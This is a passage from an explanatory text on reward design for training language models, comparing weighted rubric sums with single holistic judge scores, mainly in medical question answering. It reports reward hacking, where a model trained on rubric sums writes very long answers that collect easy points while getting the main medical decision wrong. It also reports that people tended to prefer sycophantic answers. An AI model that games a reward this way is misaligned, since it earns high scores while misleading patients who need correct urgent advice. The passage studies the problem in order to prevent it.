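Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, made the weights explicit again by splitting the comparison into about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time, and a separate network for each principle learned to score answers on it. Williams then combined the scores into one reward and trained several small language models on it.

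Human judges preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter model by a large margin to one trained with a single preference network. Networks with about a twentieth of the parameters matched the single network when each judged only one principle. The advantage seems to come from giving each network an easier task, because a weighted sum of a dozen scores can't express anything that one score couldn't.

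Williams also fitted weights to a set of human preferences. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A single preference network would have learned this preference without anyone noticing, but with separate weights a developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive. The result matches the human data slightly less well, which is intended if people favored flattery in those data.

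The seven combining rules that Williams tried, including the weighted sum, the worst score and the median, gave results too similar to tell apart. This is limited evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter, because the test of trained models used only a very small model, and many of the principles overlapped, so the rules may rarely have conflicted. Later systems have used more scores and more flexible weights. For example, in 2024 Haoxiang Wang and others trained a reward model with 19 separate scores and a network that adjusts their weights to suit the prompt.

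### One overall score or a weighted sum

A judge model can also do the weighing. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each prompt in medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They compared two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. The explicit version was the usual weighted sum, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels, in that order. In the implicit version, a judge model read the same criteria and labels and gave the whole answer one score from 1 to 10.

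The overall score gave the strongest results, beating a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, the collection of health conversations. The criteria therefore mattered even without a formula for combining them. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed weights easier to interpret but "brittle", and left the choice to practitioners.

Such weights can score an answer that misses an essential criterion above one that meets it. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, one important one, four optional ones and one pitfall, for a total of 3.8 points. An answer that misses the essential criterion and meets all the others scores 2.8. An answer that meets the essential and important criteria and avoids the pitfall, but includes nothing optional, scores only 2.6.

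In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sums like this, using medical rubrics. Its score on the detailed criteria of HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

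The cause was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer could change it. The rubric gave the same credit for a reminder to drink water as for a correct decision about whether the patient needed an ambulance, and the reminder was much easier to produce.

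The same criteria did less damage when the judge read them as one list and gave an overall score. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, describes a similar comparison. There the weighted sum looked better until the researchers corrected for the length of the answers, which were about twice as long:

| Model and measure | Weighted sum | One overall score |
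|---|---|---|
| 4B model, doctors' criteria | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| KMed, HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| KMed, HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |

The KMed team chose the overall score. Length doesn't explain everything, however, because cutting the 4B model's answers by 42% left its result on the doctors' criteria about the same. The overall score didn't solve the problem either, since 36.7 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. (The untrained model gave cautious answers that got the main decision right more often but left out most of what the detailed criteria asked for.)

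*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria by stage, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Under this curved rule, an easy point is worth little unless the answer also earns the hard ones in its group. The rule scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, almost the same as the overall score, and 35.0 on the detailed ones. The group scores are still added together, so a good result in one group can make up for a failure in another. The damage also varied by subject. In dialogue and writing, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one.

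Other studies complicate the comparison. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) found two other reward designs that beat both of Gunjal and colleagues' versions. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed and found that changing the weights barely affected how accurately the totals ranked answers; the largest gain was 0.27 percentage points. This is compatible with the medical results, because a rule can rank ordinary answers well and still fail once a model trains on it, as training produces answers that exploit the points that are easiest to earn.

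Even equal weights don't give criteria equal influence if the judge reports how confident it is. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't. If the gap is 30 points for one criterion and 10 for another, the first counts three times as much. With one judge, removing these differences lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's random errors. Limiting how far any one criterion could move the total worked better.

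With an overall score, the judge supplies the weights instead of the designer, and they may differ from one answer to the next. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that such a score doesn't show which parts of an answer were strong or weak. Changing the judge can also change the reward, even if the written criteria stay the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore treats the choice of judge as part of the design, and trains on several judges at once, using their disagreement as part of the signal. A designer with a single judge can at least measure its relative weights by editing one thing at a time in a sample of answers, as the medical researchers did, and checking how much the score changes when the most important sentence is removed.
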